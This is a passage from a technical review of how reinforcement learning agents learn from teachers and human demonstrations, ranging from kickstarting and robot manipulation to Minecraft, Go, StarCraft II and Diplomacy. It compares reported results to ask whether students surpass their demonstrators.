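Schmitt and colleagues also trained a large student with a large teacher, and it did better than the large student with the small teacher. If the large teacher scored about 51.9, like the large agent trained from scratch, then this student beat its teacher without having a bigger network. But the student's training came on top of the teacher's, and the extra experience might explain the gain.

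DeepMind later tested this explanation with AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar 3D tasks over several attempts. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher and then a student of the same size. Even when the teacher's experience was counted toward the student's total, the student did much better than the teacher did with that same total. The researchers suspect that networks trained from scratch form poor internal representations early on that are hard to undo, while a new student with a competent teacher avoids forming them. The gains shrank when they repeated the process with the student as the next teacher.

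The larger network also depended on the teacher much more than the one in the 2018 experiment. Trained from scratch, a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. When the small network served as its teacher for the first 4 billion frames, the large one did clearly better than the small one. The gain can't be split into a part from size and a part from imitation, because the extra size helped only when combined with imitation. These comparisons used one training run per setting.

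In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) varied the student's size and used five teachers for each game or simulated robot. His method is PPO plus a forward KL term with a constant weight. Each score is the student's score divided by the teacher's.

| Student's size relative to the teacher | 11 Atari games | 4 simulated robots | 4 Procgen games, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
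| Same | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| About 3 to 7 times larger | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the student as large as the teacher, and making it even larger adds little. Only the Atari gains are clearly too large to be due to chance. On the Procgen levels used in training, even the larger student did worse than the teacher, scoring 0.95. The modest gains fit the earlier result for constant weights, where the student scored 41.2, or 1.04 times its teacher's 39.7. Spigler also found that lower weights let the student surpass its teacher by more, while higher weights made it learn faster.

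On a subset of the Atari games, the larger network reached 1.16 times the teacher's score with Spigler's method, but only 0.38 times when trained on reward alone. However, his students trained for 2 million steps and their Atari teachers for 10 million, so the comparison mainly shows that imitation saves training time.

He also damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their networks. On Atari, the damaged teachers fell to 0.34 times their original score. Larger students trained with both reward and imitation reached 0.64 times that original score, compared with 0.46 for those trained on imitation alone.

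### A separate expert for each task

In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a separate expert for each task and had one large student learn from all of them. The student scored 73.8, compared with 51.9 for a network of the same size trained from scratch. It reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames, while the network trained from scratch took 8.14 billion. The student's size can't explain these gains, but the experts' own training, which the frame counts omit, very likely explains much of them. Schmitt and colleagues do not report the experts' average score, so the result shows that the student did better than reward-only training, but not whether it did better than its teachers.

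The student beat one of its experts, the one trained on laser tag against a single opponent. Hits were so rare in that task that the expert learned nothing. The expert for the version with three opponents scored hits more often and learned to play well. The student learned from that expert and used the skill against a single opponent. Population based training quickly reduced the useless expert's weight to zero.

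In a maze task, agents had to return repeatedly to the same goal from random starting points. The agent trained from scratch never learned to remember the layout, but the expert did. Although the imitation term concerns only actions, the student could not predict the expert's next turn without remembering the maze, so it learned to remember the layout too.

A student that imitated the experts without any reward finished well behind the kickstarted one, and the gap widened during training. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that a student needs the reward to outperform its teacher. Spigler found exceptions on Atari, where same-size students trained only by imitation scored 1.07 times their teachers' score and larger ones 1.09 times. On new Procgen levels, his students without a reward stayed below their teachers at every size.

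The teacher must also have some skill relevant to the new task. *REPAINT* (Tao, Genc and colleagues, 2021) reports that kickstarting usually helps little when the student's task is very different from the teacher's.

### Setting the weight by comparison with reward-only training

*TGRL* (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning; Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the weight on imitation according to whether the teacher is helping. It trains two policies together, one on reward and imitation and the other on reward alone. The imitation weight is α/(1 + c), where α is its upper limit and c is never negative. When the policy with the teacher earns more reward than the other, c falls and the weight rises; when it earns less, the weight falls. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so the reward-only policy also benefits indirectly from the teacher.

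The TGRL experiments mainly used teachers that can see more than their students. In one maze, the teacher knows which of two cells holds the goal and walks straight there. The student can find out only by first touching a button, which the teacher never does. A student that only imitates reaches the fork and guesses, so it succeeds half the time. In a harder test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a given angle using only touch. Reward-only training succeeded 47 per cent of the time, imitation 54 per cent and TGRL 73 per cent. The TGRL student still did not match its teacher, which knew the pen's position and succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

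The student outperformed deliberately weakened teachers. In the maze with the button, it always succeeded, even when its teacher succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. In a lava-crossing task, where a standard reward-only algorithm never succeeded, the student succeeded 65 per cent of the time with a 40 per cent teacher and 97 per cent with an 80 per cent teacher. When the robot hand had full information and a weak teacher, the student outperformed the teacher but reached about the same final level as reward-only training, though in less time.

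On the touch-only task, TGRL beat every constant weight that Shenfeld and colleagues tried, but they did not compare it with simple fades, which had done best in the 2018 experiments. They also compared TGRL with COSIL, which adjusts the weight to keep the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. With the best of eight distances for each task, COSIL did about as well as TGRL on three of four tasks, but its average over all eight distances was much worse. TGRL avoids the search for a good distance but requires training a second policy. If the second policy learns nothing, the student can easily beat it, and the weight may stay high for too long.

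Developers of language models also use fading. *SG-OPD* (2026) adds some of the teacher's correct solutions early in training, when most of the student's own attempts fail, and then smoothly reduces their weight. Fading assumes that the teacher is most useful at the beginning, but an early step towards a better teacher can also do harm. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that each update moves the student only part of the way towards the teacher, and that the teacher's actions may on average lower the reward of a student whose other behaviour hasn't changed.

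## Robots and Minecraft: demonstrations where reward is rare

In the kickstarting experiments, even the network without a teacher found enough reward to learn from. On many robot tasks, and in the building game Minecraft, random actions earn almost no reward. For example, a robot arm rewarded only for lifting a block to a target in the air will hardly ever grip the block if it moves at random.

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and make tools from them, usually starting with wood. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row, which takes three seconds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate that a random policy has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

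If every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce. A successful demonstration contains the whole sequence of actions up to the reward, so the learner can start from those actions and improve on them.

### A robot arm and the Q-filter

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to build towers of blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. In the hardest version of the task, the reward is 1 if every block is in place and 0 otherwise.

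Their method trains two networks. The actor is the learner's policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and then continues with its own policy. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The demonstrations affect this process in two ways:

- Both networks learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A second buffer holds the demonstrations, and each update uses 128 steps from it along with 1,024 of the learner's own. The critic therefore sees rewarded steps from the start.
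- A cloning loss pulls the actor towards the demonstrator's actions in the recorded situations. It is the squared distance between the two actions.

With a constant cloning loss, the learner could not improve much on the demonstrator. Nair and colleagues therefore apply the loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the learner's:

loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² × (1 if Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), otherwise 0)

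This rule, called the Q-filter, applies the cloning loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the learner's own. Suppose the critic estimates that the soufflé has a 30 per cent chance of rising if the learner opens the oven door now, as the cook did, and a 50 per cent chance if the learner keeps it shut, as its current policy would. The filter then drops that moment from the cloning loss, but keeps the cook's handling of the eggs if the critic still rates that above the learner's.

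The filter's accuracy depends on the critic's. The critic also rates each action on the basis that the learner will take over afterwards, so a good action may look worthless early in training if the learner can't yet follow it up. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that the cloning loss stops only when the critic rates the learner's action clearly above the demonstrator's. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, if the learner's action is rated 10, the loss continues to apply as long as the demonstrator's action is rated above 9.

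Nair and colleagues compared their method with cloning, with reward-only training, and with cloning followed by training on reward. All the methods except pure cloning used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the place where the block ended up had been the goal. This lets the arm learn from failures, but it can't teach the arm to lift a block if the block never leaves the table.

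The table gives success rates in per cent. Each is the median of the best rates reached in a few training runs, except for six blocks, which had only one run. The first block is already in place, so a tower of two requires moving one block.

| Tower and reward | Cloning | Reward only | Cloning, then reward | Q-filter method | Q-filter method with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, on completion | 65 | 0 | 65 | 99 | 97 |
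| 3 blocks, on completion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 89 |
| 4 blocks, on completion | – | – | – | 1 | 54 |
| 4 blocks, for each block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 73 |
| 5 blocks, for each block | – | – | – | 49 | 50 |
| 6 blocks, for each block | – | – | – | 4 | 32 |

Cloning first and then training on reward was no better than cloning alone. The actor started with useful behaviour, but the critic's initial estimates were poor and destroyed that behaviour almost immediately.

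The last column adds resets, which start some training attempts partway through a demonstration. A learner that starts with four blocks stacked only has to discover the next step. Resets helped with the tallest towers but hurt with shorter ones, and they require a simulator that can start from any state.

The cloning loss mattered more than the filter. Without the loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks. With four blocks and no cloning loss, it learned to place one more block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking down blocks that had already earned a reward. Without the filter, the arm learned more slowly with three blocks, but the results for taller towers were mixed.

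Nair and colleagues say their learner often outperforms the demonstrator, but they compare its success rates only with those of other training methods. The claim is most plausible for a task where the arm slides a puck to a target beyond its reach, because only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. For the towers, they discarded more than half the demonstrations because the tower fell when the person released a block. With six blocks, the person may therefore have succeeded less than half the time, but the learner succeeded only 32 per cent of the time.

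### A robot hand and a fading demonstration term

DAPG (Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient) reduces the demonstrations' influence according to a schedule. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced it for a simulated five-fingered hand. The developers used a sensor glove to record 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks (moving a ball, opening a door, hammering a nail and turning a pen), according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022).

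The learner first clones the demonstrations. It then trains on reward with an update that *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) writes as the sum of two terms:

Σ (learner's steps) ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ (demonstrated steps) ∇log π(a|s) · w(s, a)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes each action more or less likely according to its advantage A. The second has the same form, so it treats every demonstrated action as if it had an advantage of w. The weight w decays exponentially to zero during training. Unlike the Q-filter, this schedule doesn't distinguish the demonstrator's good actions from the bad ones.

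DAPG needed up to 30 times less experience than reward-only training. The reward-only learners solved the tasks only after the developers had designed rewards for intermediate progress, and even then their movements looked unnatural and failed more easily when conditions changed.

These results concern reward-only training. DAPG's developers say in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that it outperformed the demonstrations in simulation while keeping some of their style. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* reports a later test in which a policy trained with the ball starting in a strip of table 30 centimetres wide succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time there, but 69 per cent of the time when the strip was 50 centimetres wide.

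The second term isn't always necessary. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, both DAPG and cloning followed by reward training reached high success rates on every task. The latter sequence failed for the block-stacking arm, so that failure was probably due more to the untrained critic than to the sequence itself.

### Atari and the count of 14 games

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a method that learns from both demonstrations and reward. The learner estimates the value of every possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. DQfD adds a loss that raises the estimated value of the demonstrator's action until it is at least 0.8 above every alternative. The learner trains on the demonstrations alone before it starts to play, then on a mixture of the demonstrations and its own games.

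The weight on the extra loss never decreases, and Nair and colleagues object that this can prevent the learner from improving on the demonstrator. But the loss applies only in recorded situations. The human player recorded between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game, while the learner played for 200 million, so the loss did not apply to most of what the learner encountered.

On 42 Atari games, DQfD's results against each kind of comparison were as follows:

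- It scored higher than the best human recording in 14 games and higher than the worst in 29. In the other 13 games, it did not beat even the worst recording.
- It did better than a reward-only algorithm over the first million steps in 41 games. The reward-only algorithm took 83 million steps on average to catch up.
- It scored higher than any previously published deep reinforcement learning result in 11 games.

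A pure clone scored lower than the human in every game, so the reward was essential to the 14 wins. But some of those wins came in games where the human played badly. In Breakout and Pong, two of the 14, the reward-only algorithm was already much better than the human.

Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, are not among the 14. Demonstrations helped DQfD beat earlier algorithms on all three. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 4,740, compared with 3,706 for the best earlier result. But it did not beat the best human recording in any of these games, where demonstrations were most useful for exploration. In Hero, it beat both the best human recording and the best earlier algorithm, scoring 105,929 against the algorithm's 23,038.

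DQfD trains more often on steps where its reward predictions were worse. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, this made it use the demonstrations more as training continued, rather than phasing them out. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became more useful as the learner reached new parts of the game.

### Learning Minecraft from video

All of these methods need recordings that include the demonstrator's actions. The internet has a lot of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, solved this by training a separate model to infer the actions.

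Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model to infer the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model identified keypresses with 90.6 per cent accuracy, and they used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video.

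A policy cloned from the labelled videos could chop down trees and sometimes make a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on videos of the early game, and it made 2.5 times as many tables.

The reinforcement learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The learner earns points for each item on the way, up to a limit for most items. The rewarded items up to and including an iron pickaxe are worth 24 points in total, and a diamond pickaxe is worth another 8. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, so rewards are still far apart.

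### The penalty in place of an entropy bonus

Random actions are of little use in Minecraft, so Baker and colleagues replaced the usual entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(pretrained ‖ learner)

When the learner has no reason to prefer one action, the penalty makes it act like a human player. Kickstarting makes the same substitution and also uses the forward KL. Here the teacher is a clone of human players.

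The forward KL penalty was meant to stop the learner from forgetting skills before it could use them, and it suits this because it mainly penalises dropped behaviour. The cloned policy never smelted iron in its own play, because it never completed the many earlier steps. But it had trained on videos of players using furnaces, so it might be able to smelt iron if it reached a furnace with ore. Reinforcement learning on wood and stone tools could erase that ability before the learner got there.

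The weight ρ started at 0.2, and Baker and colleagues multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. A high constant weight stopped the learner from improving its reward, while a low one did not protect its skills. They say the decay guarantees that the learner can eventually maximise the reward, however far it has to move from human behaviour. But after the roughly 4,000 rounds in the experiment, ρ would still have been about 0.027, so the learner was still being pushed somewhat to act like the videos when training ended.

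| Starting policy | Extra term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Clone of all the videos | KL penalty | About 13 points; mined iron ore and made furnaces but never smelted iron |
| Same clone, trained further on early-game videos | KL penalty | About 25 points; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games |
| Same clone, trained further on early-game videos | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

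The run without a penalty learned to make only the four items that its starting policy could already make. Baker and colleagues tested five learning rates for this run and used the best, because the run did even worse at the rate they used with the penalty. Each result comes from one training run, but the differences are too large to explain easily by chance.

The run that started from the clone of all the videos illustrates the limit of coverage. It got as far as needing to smelt iron, then failed. Baker and colleagues think this happened because the clone was too unlikely to smelt it, even with the right materials.

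Starting from a better clone did not guarantee a better result from reinforcement learning. Training the clone on videos of contractors building houses had made it produce 213 times as many crafting tables, a far bigger improvement than training on early-game videos gave. In a preliminary comparison, reinforcement learning from the house-building clone was ahead at first. After 800,000 games, the run that started from the early-game clone overtook it and showed signs of learning to smelt iron. This suggests that a starting policy should be judged partly by the rare skills it retains, which its initial score doesn't measure.

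### How the Minecraft learner compared with people

The learner made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of games, compared with 57 per cent for human players with the same goal and time limit. It found a diamond in almost 20 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for the humans, but made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent, compared with their 12 per cent.

The learner was better than people at the first, slightly better at the second and much worse at the third. Most people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, but the learner did so only about one time in eight. The pickaxe requires three diamonds, so the learner may have run out of time before it found enough.

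These people were contractors, not the players in the online videos, so the comparison is with skilled humans rather than strictly with the demonstrators. The video players weren't trying to make a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes, and they have no score. The comparison with reward-only training is much clearer, because that training achieved almost nothing.

### Robots that practise in the real world

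The Minecraft learner took 16.8 billion actions, equivalent to about 27 years of continuous play. Physical robots can't practise for that long, so they need a starting policy that already succeeds fairly often.

Recent systems start from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents one from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training method, RECAP, begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, it then works as follows.

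1. The model trains on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes control remotely to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Each step costs one point and failure costs many, so fast successes score highest.
4. The method uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. It labels the action "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. An operator's corrections always get a positive label.
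5. The model trains to predict all the recorded actions given their labels. In use, it receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well.

This is close to the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, in which the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on a good outcome. RECAP conditions directly on a yes-or-no label instead of using the exponential of the reward. Its reference policy is the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data, so it changes as the robot collects more of its own attempts. The demonstrations stay in the data but become a smaller share of it.

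Amin and colleagues say that human corrections help the robot avoid large mistakes and find solutions it would not try by itself. But an operator who interrupts a moving robot can't easily improve details such as its overall speed, so the robot has to learn those from reward.

The robot folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso with a commercial machine. The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the model after step 1 on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and failed about half as often. It succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In a test with one orange T-shirt and strict rules about the collar, it reached a 97 per cent success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts without any human corrections.

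On folding T-shirts and shorts, it also beat two standard ways of training on the same robot data, which barely improved on the model from step 1.

Amin and colleagues train on experience partly to improve on the human operators' speed and reliability, but they don't report the operators' speed or success rate. The doubled output doesn't show whether the model became better than the operators, because the model after step 1 may have been much slower than the people it imitated.

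Two papers from September 2026 report similar gains over the starting policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a small policy that edits the large model's actions, and accounts for the delay between seeing and moving during training. With ten minutes of robot practice and no human intervention during training, the average success rate rose from 42 to 97 per cent (29 of 30 attempts). *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trained a model with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Its average success rate on four real tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent, compared with 61.4 for the best rival. Practice improved a cloned policy in both papers, but each clone initially failed more than half the time, so it could improve a lot without matching a competent operator.

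## Go, StarCraft II and Diplomacy: three uses of human game records

Game-playing programs often have far more demonstrations and practice than robots do, because websites store records of human games and a program can play against itself millions of times. Developers have used human records to train a starting policy in Go, to keep the learner close to human play throughout training in StarCraft II, and to inform the program's planning in Diplomacy. In Diplomacy there is also a new reason to stay close to the demonstrator, because a program that has to cooperate with people needs to play in ways they expect.

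### A starting policy for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and compete for territory. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. The team first trained a clone on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time. A copy of the clone then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no penalty for departing from human play.

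The reward-trained policy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the clone. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program ranked as a good amateur on the same server. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations per move, while the policy simulated none. Earlier clones had won 11 per cent of their games against Pachi, but they were also worse at predicting human moves. These scores show that the policy improved on the clone, but they don't necessarily show that it played better than the people the clone imitated.

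The complete AlphaGo also looked ahead, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many continuations from the current position, and at each point in a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result so far of simulations that included the move, P is the probability that a policy assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy gives high probability and gradually relies more on simulation results.

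The clone was the weaker player, but AlphaGo played better when P came from the clone than when it came from the reward-trained policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because the clone learned from people, who consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. The reward-trained policy was more useful for judging positions. AlphaGo was stronger with a network that learned to predict winners from that policy's games than with one that learned from the clone's games.

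AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It had learned from amateur games played on a Go server, so the complete program was clearly better than its demonstrators, though much of that advantage came from search.

### Why Go did not need human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one network to give both move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. In each position, a search guided by this network ran 1,600 simulations. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, s, which usually favoured much stronger moves than p did. Training then minimised

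(z − v)² − Σ s(a) · log p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing large. Here z is the actual result of the game. The sum is the same cross-entropy that kickstarting uses, but the teacher is the learner's own search. As the network improves, so does the search, so imitating it sets no fixed ceiling.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human moves. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

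AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, giving the highest probability to the actual move in 49.0 per cent of positions, compared with 54.3 per cent. It better predicted the winners of those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. A larger, stronger version, trained for 40 days, matched the professional's move 51.3 per cent of the time, so stronger play was not always less human-like.

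The larger version also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which shows that human games were unnecessary for reaching this level. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from a clone of human players. Because it also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, the match doesn't show whether the human start held Master back.

Several features of Go made this possible:

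- The program knows the rules exactly and can see the whole board, so its search can simulate any continuation correctly.
- There are at most 362 choices per turn, and every game ends within 722 moves.
- When a program plays itself, one side wins every game. Even two random players therefore produce both wins and losses to learn from, unlike a random robot arm that always scores zero.
- Go has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a policy that reaches the theoretical equilibrium cannot lose on average to any opponent when the game is balanced, however that opponent plays.

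### A penalty throughout training in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, too, one player's gain is the other's loss, but self-play from random behaviour worked badly there. Players build an economy and control up to hundreds of units in real time, and they can't see most of what their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game takes thousands of actions.

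They give an example of why exploration is hard. Suppose a learner has become good with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so training discourages aircraft. To discover that aircraft can be better, the learner would have to build them and use them well in the same game. That requires a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation will almost never produce. *SCC* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft program, also says that human records supply strategies that are "extremely hard for reinforcement learning to learn from scratch".

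DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, used recorded human games in three main ways:

1. It started as a clone of the human players.
2. Throughout reinforcement learning, it paid a KL penalty for differing from the clone.
3. In some training games, it received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player built things, and earned extra reward for following it.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these additions on one map with one of the game's three races. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

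| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reward only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reward | 936 |
| Clone as the starting policy, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

For comparison, a program that never acts scored 0, and the easiest and hardest built-in opponents tested scored 418 and 603. Reward-only training scored below the easiest one. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, so the test doesn't rule out success with much longer training.

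Training AlphaStar's clone on reward added only 84 Elo points over imitation alone. The KL penalty added another 380, enough to win about nine games in ten against the version without it. Starting from human play without a penalty had been enough for AlphaGo. AlphaStar's results are closer to those in Minecraft, where the learner without a penalty lost skills before it could use them. The penalty keeps some probability on aircraft and other human strategies while the learner is still bad at them.

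The full AlphaStar program trained for 44 days in a league, where it played many past versions of itself and other agents that specialised in finding its weaknesses. It then played anonymously against people online, with limits on how fast it could act. The clone had ranked above 84 per cent of human players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent, so they were almost certainly better than most of the people in the training data.

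This result need not conflict with kickstarting, where a constant imitation weight left the student barely ahead of its teacher. A constant penalty can be weak or strong, and the clone of many people covers more strategies than one small trained agent. Vinyals and colleagues also compared the penalty only with no penalty, so one that faded during training might have done better still.

### Human-likeness as a goal

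In AlphaStar, the penalty was meant to help the program win. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well and also play like people. They give the example that a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow human drivers' conventions, even if cars trained together would have settled on a different rule. People also find it hard to learn from a program whose moves they don't understand.

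Cloning alone gives human-like moves but often weak play. The best chess clones at the time, the Maia models, each imitated players in a narrow band of skill. When the clones of weak players chose their most likely moves, they played better than the people they imitated, because this averaged out individual mistakes. The clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 was weaker than those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

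Jacob and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search to these clones. Earlier researchers had shown that the search approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty on KL(τ ‖ π), where τ is the policy that supplies the move probabilities and π is the policy the search produces. So when AlphaGo used a human clone in its search, it was in effect applying a KL penalty too. A larger constant in the search bonus strengthens this penalty and keeps the search closer to the clone.

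The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly, using 50 simulations per move.

| Players predicted | Clone alone | Constant 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
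| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search made every clone slightly more human-like, and too much made it less so. The best setting improved predictions by 0.2 points for the weakest chess players and 1.1 for the strongest. Jacob and colleagues think strong players plan further ahead, so a model that plans predicts them better.

The gains in strength were much larger. In both games, most settings improved prediction and strength, and some programs won more than 90 per cent of games against the clone while still predicting human moves better than it did. Greater strength reduced the resemblance to human play only when the penalty became quite weak. These programs did not play people, so the results show a large improvement over the clone but not whether the programs were better than the demonstrators.

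### Why Diplomacy is different

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the support is useful only if the other player attacks there. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's share of the score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equal players would average 14.3 per cent.

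The equilibrium guarantee for Go doesn't extend to Diplomacy, because success depends on which players cooperate. Copies of one program can develop their own conventions for offering support and forming alliances, and play very well together. People use other conventions, so the same program may misread their moves and make offers they don't recognise. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that even unlimited computing power would not solve this. Self-play gives a program no reason to arrive at human conventions, just as a program that invented a language this way would have no reason to invent English.

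Starting from human play doesn't prevent the problem. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) cloned players from more than 150,000 games and then trained the clone through self-play. Both versions beat popular programs with hand-written rules. But according to Jacob and colleagues, self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the resulting agent did worse than the clone against other human-like agents.

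### piKL and the weight λ

Ordinary tree search doesn't suit a game with simultaneous moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed piKL, which puts a KL penalty into a different kind of search. Each player i is assumed to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where πᵢ is the player's policy for the current turn and τᵢ is the human clone's. The weight λ has the same role as β, but here it applies while the program is choosing a move. Changing it requires no retraining. On each turn, the search works as follows.

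1. The clone suggests up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each player draws one set from its current policy.
3. A network that predicts final scores estimates what every alternative would have earned against the other players' draws. The search keeps a running average, Q(a), for each alternative a.
4. Each player's policy changes to

π(a) ∝ exp( [ Q(a) + λ log τ(a) ] / (κ + λ) )

5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, then plays according to the average of its policies.

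As the search continues, κ shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the penalised optimum again, except that Q now depends on what six other players are likely to do. A very large λ gives the clone's own policy. At λ = 0, the search ignores the clone's probabilities and looks only for the orders with the highest Q among the clone's suggestions.

Lowering λ shifts play from imitating people towards pursuing small advantages. Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, and B would raise the player's expected share of the score by 2 percentage points. With κ near zero and the other players' behaviour fixed, the formula gives B a probability of 12 per cent at λ = 0.1, 45 per cent at λ = 0.01 and almost 100 per cent at λ = 0.001.

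Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.1, it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone and predicted human orders about as accurately. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than a search without a penalty and was about 6 per cent better at predicting human orders. A weak penalty therefore made the search stronger, probably because it made the search's forecasts of the other players more realistic. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the clone.

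They also put piKL, at λ = 0.001, in a mixed pool of eight programs. It averaged 32.9 per cent of the score, against 31.3 for the best search without a penalty and 7.9 for the clone. The penalty improved the score slightly, but most of the gain over the clone came from the search itself.

### Diplodocus and a range of λ values

Using a single λ means treating every player as departing from typical human play to the same extent. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution. Each time the search updates a player's policy, it draws a value of λ for that player. The higher the value, the more the player acts like the clone instead of looking for the best move. Using a distribution also leaves more probability on bad moves than a single low λ would.

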